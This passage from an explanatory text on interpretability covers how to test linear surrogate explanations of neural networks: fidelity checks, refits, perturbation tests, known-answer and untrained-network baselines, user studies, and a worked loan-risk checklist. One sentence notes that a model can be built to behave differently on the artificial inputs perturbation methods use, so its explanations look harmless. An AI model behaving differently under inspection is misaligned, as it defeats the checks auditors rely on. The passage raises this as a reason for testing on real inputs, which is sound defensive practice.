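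A coefficient of zero also means something different from a zero in LassoNet. In f = x1(1 + x2), x2 has a coefficient of zero because it has no effect when x1 is at its mean of zero, but it still changes the output whenever x1 takes another value. If the function is x1x2, both coefficients should be zero, but then the formula removes the product as well. The model can only approximate the product by using a tiny coefficient and a very large correction.

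To train NIMO, Xu and colleagues alternate between taking a gradient step for the network and calculating the best coefficients exactly. On simulated data with 50 features and 200 training examples, NIMO's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 1.34 for LassoNet and 13.7 for an ordinary network. However, Xu and colleagues generated the data from linear terms with nonlinear corrections, the structure NIMO assumes. NIMO can't represent terms such as x1² unless the analyst adds them as features.

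On real data the advantage was smaller. All the methods performed similarly on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. NIMO predicted Boston house prices much better than the Lasso and about as well as the other networks. It also gave a much smaller coefficient than the Lasso did to a feature based on the share of Black residents. Xu and colleagues suggest that this feature may be irrelevant to the prediction. The smaller coefficient is weak evidence for this, because correlated features could carry much of the same information.

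## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Every procedure for fitting a surrogate returns coefficients, whether or not they are useful. Five tests can identify the bad ones. Running them in the order below can save work, because the early tests take little compute and a failure often makes the later ones unnecessary.

| Test | What a failure rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
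| 1. Compare surrogate and network on fresh inputs from the intended use | Using the surrogate in place of the network on those inputs | Whether the slopes are right |
| 2. Refit on new samples | Quoting single coefficients or a ranking | Whether the repeated answer is right |
| 3. Change a feature and rerun the network | Using the coefficient to predict that change | Other changes, and effects in the real world |
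| 4. Apply the procedure to a function with a known answer | Trusting the procedure on similar data | Whether the real network resembles that function |
| 5. Apply the procedure to untrained networks | Claiming that the result reflects what the network learned | Whether the network learned the right thing |

### An explanation as a statistical estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure error. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error. For a global surrogate, the questions are what the network outputs on inputs from a chosen distribution, the allowed explanations are linear models, and the error is the squared difference between the linear model's output and the network's.

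The paper separates four problems that people often lump together:

- the estimate varies from sample to sample;
- even the best allowed explanation fits badly;
- several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the data do not identify one of them;
- the analyst measured one thing and made a claim about another.

More data helps only with the first of these. With the duplicated income column, for example, a slight ridge penalty splits the weight equally between the two columns on every sample, so the surrogate passes the test of repeated fits even though the network ignores one of the columns. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or testing the network further, for example by changing only one column and observing how the output responds.

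### Fresh inputs and repeated fits

The inputs for the fidelity test must come from the setting where people will use the explanation. When the mean of x1 shifted in the running example, the old surrogate's mean squared error rose fivefold. The analyst should also measure the error separately for groups that matter, such as refused applicants. Real inputs also matter because a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless because it behaves differently on the artificial inputs that perturbation methods generate.

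A test that refits the surrogate several times should vary every choice the analyst made arbitrarily, including the random seed, the sample of inputs and, for local surrogates, the width of the neighbourhood.

### Predicting the response to a stated change

To check a slope directly, which neither of these tests does, the analyst picks a change someone cares about, such as £5,000 more income, and runs the network on real applicants before and after the change. The analyst then compares the change in the network's output with the surrogate's prediction, which is the coefficient times the size of the input change.

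A global linear surrogate predicts the same response to a given change in a feature for every input, so it can at best be right on average. In the running example, the surrogate gives x1 a positive slope, but raising x1 lowers the network's output for 16% of inputs. The analyst should therefore report the spread of the network's actual responses next to the coefficient.

### Why an attribution cannot replace this test

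It would be convenient to read the response off an attribution without rerunning the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail completely for methods with two properties:

- completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution;
- linearity: if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

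SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness, which means their attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Because the baseline may be far from the input, these attributions can mislead a reader who wants to know how small changes in the input affect the output. For example, take f(x) = x² at x = 1, with a baseline of x = −2. There is only one feature, so its attribution must be 1 − 4 = −3. A reader might conclude that raising x lowers the output, but the slope at x = 1 is +2, so a small increase in x raises it.

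The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Then for any behaviour near x and any number, some model behaves that way and has that number as its attribution. The proof adjusts the function outside the range until its average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution.

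Therefore, no rule based only on the attribution can reliably determine whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. If a rule has at least a 90% chance of answering "raises" for every model where that is correct, it also has at least a 90% chance of giving that answer for some model where raising the feature lowers the output. Ignoring the attribution and answering "raises" at random 90% of the time would work as well.

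This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. Suppose f = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline has mean 0 and variance 0.75. At x = 1 the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

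They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well attributions show whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. LIME had only 100 samples to fit at least 784 coefficients on the images, so its result there is weak evidence against it.

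The theorem does not apply to rerunning the network, because the evidence then comes from the range in question. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and the network's slope never exceeds 1. Five runs are enough, at increases of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. If all five outputs equal the original, the output cannot differ from it by 0.01 anywhere in between. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting such sensitivity more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

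*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead, which in the running example would mean giving x1x2 its own score.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Haufe and colleagues object that, for many explanation methods, the only definition of the problem is the method itself. For example, "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, did not specify which features a correct explanation should highlight, so nobody could show that LIME had chosen the wrong ones. Analysts can check this on synthetic data because they write the function themselves and know which features are correct.

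A popular way to test an explanation is to delete the features it ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. This test does not detect suppressor variables, which help the model predict the target without being associated with it themselves. Deleting a suppressor can change the output a lot, so an explanation that ranks it highly scores well. The analyst has to decide before the test whether to score a suppressor by its effect on the output or by its association with the target.

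An easy version of the test keeps the real table of inputs but replaces the network with a known formula. Suppose the formula lowers a borrower's risk by 0.2 percentage points for each £1,000 of income above £20,000 and is flat below that. If incomes are normally distributed with a mean of £35,000 and a standard deviation of £15,000, the surrogate's slope is −0.17 percentage points per £1,000, and it explains 94% of the variance. But for the 9% of borrowers who earn less than £15,000, another £5,000 of income would not change their risk, while the surrogate predicts a fall of 0.84 points. A surrogate that explains 94% of the variance in the real network's output could have the same problem.

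### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same kind of result for a version of the language model BERT with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Linear classifiers trained on its internal activations still predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

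The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and compute

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty of them are enough to reach 0.048, and none needs training.

The paper applied this test with 100 randomised networks per task. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

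The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using the model Pythia-160m. A linear model fitted to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and clearly better by the final layers. So the network builds some geographical structure as it processes a name, but most of the structure the linear model used was already in the embeddings.

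These experiments fitted linear models to internal activations. A surrogate fitted to a network's output needs a slightly different reading, because an untrained network is still a function that a surrogate can describe correctly, even with a good score. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341, and the best line explains 73% of it (0.25). The share is the same on average for a whole hidden layer with random weights and no bias terms. Eshbaugh's linearity scores of 0.67 for concrete and 0.70 for California houses are no higher than that, although those networks were deeper and their inputs were not Gaussian.

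λ is therefore a poor score to use in this test. If the claim is that a network has learned something about borrowers, a better score is how well the surrogate's predictions agree with actual defaults.

### Whether seeing coefficients helps people

An explanation can pass all these tests without helping anyone make a better decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments on this question with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. This is a best case for a surrogate, because the coefficients described the model exactly.

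People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that coefficient usually corrected the mistake less than people who could not, even though seeing it could have helped them notice the mistake.

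| Experiment | Participants | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Own estimates first | 1,000 | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| No simulation step, no warning | 397 | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| No simulation step, with a warning | 403 | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

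The warning told participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That fits the results, although the experiments did not measure attention. Having users make their own estimate first and flagging unusual inputs are therefore two easy precautions.

More recent studies differ in design but also find little benefit for accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals. Of those who had to choose whether to use a model, 63.9% used it after seeing plots of how it worked, compared with 60.2% without the plots. Average errors were 108.8 bicycles with the plots and 115.9 without. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers calculate that they would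 have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect such a small effect on error. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised use of the model from 51% to 74%, a much larger effect than showing the plots.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They compared showing eight versions of Shapley values with showing no explanation. None significantly improved reviewers' accuracy, though the estimates are imprecise and a moderate gain remains possible. Three versions raised the odds of greater confidence by about half. Common technical scores, including deletion tests, did not predict which explanations people found clear, so good results on the five tests are no substitute for a trial with users.

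*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) comes closest to testing a global surrogate. The researchers showed 340 people the weights of a linear surrogate, a decision tree or both, and asked them to predict a neural network's classifications. The weights helped most for wine quality, where the pattern was close to linear, and the tree helped most for mushrooms, where it was not. People found it harder to choose a change that would flip the network's answer than to predict the answer. ExpO's user study also measured how well people could control a network, not how well they could judge its mistakes. It found that people reached a target price faster with better explanations.

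Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) found in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much, and that the degree of overreliance differs between models that seem equally interpretable. In another experiment, reported in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a points score or as equivalent logical rules. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it, but both effects were smaller when its coefficients were not whole numbers.

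### A worked checklist

Take the lender's surrogate for the risk of default again, now fitted to its network's predictions for 1,000 applications:

g = 26.6 + 8 · missed − 0.5 · history − 0.2 · income

The output is in percentage points and income is in thousands of pounds. The lender wants to show an auditor how predicted risk varies with income on average, and to tell the 10% of applicants it refuses that earning £5,000 more would lower their predicted risk by 1 point.

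The explanation must meet three requirements set before testing. Its typical error must be below 2 points, the 95% interval for its income coefficient must be narrower than 0.05, and its predicted effect of £5,000 must be within 0.5 points of the network's response. The third requirement applies to the average response when the explanation is for the auditor, and to at least 80% of individual responses when it is for refused applicants.

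| Test | Summary for the auditor | Advice to refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on 5,000 new applications | Typical error 1.7 points, R² 0.85: pass | Typical error 1.9 points: pass |
| 1,000 bootstrap refits | Income coefficient −0.21 to −0.19: pass | Same result: pass |
| Raise income by £5,000 and rerun the network | Average fall 1.0 point: pass | Average fall 0.1 points, and only 22% within 0.5 points of the prediction: **reject** |
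| Real inputs with a known formula that ignores credit history | Recovers the income slope and gives history a coefficient of 0.00: pass | Not needed |
| 100 untrained networks | One surrogate matches actual defaults as well as the real one, so p = 2/101 = 0.02: pass | Not needed |

The surrogate is good enough for the auditor's summary, provided the lender also reports that responses differ between applicants. The lender should not use it to advise refused applicants, even though the fit is close and the coefficients are stable. Many of these applicants have low incomes, and the network's predictions hardly change with income below about £20,000.

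The lender can instead run the network twice for each refused applicant, once with their actual income and once with £5,000 more. For someone earning £12,000, the network might predict a risk of 24% both times, where the surrogate would have predicted a fall to 23%.
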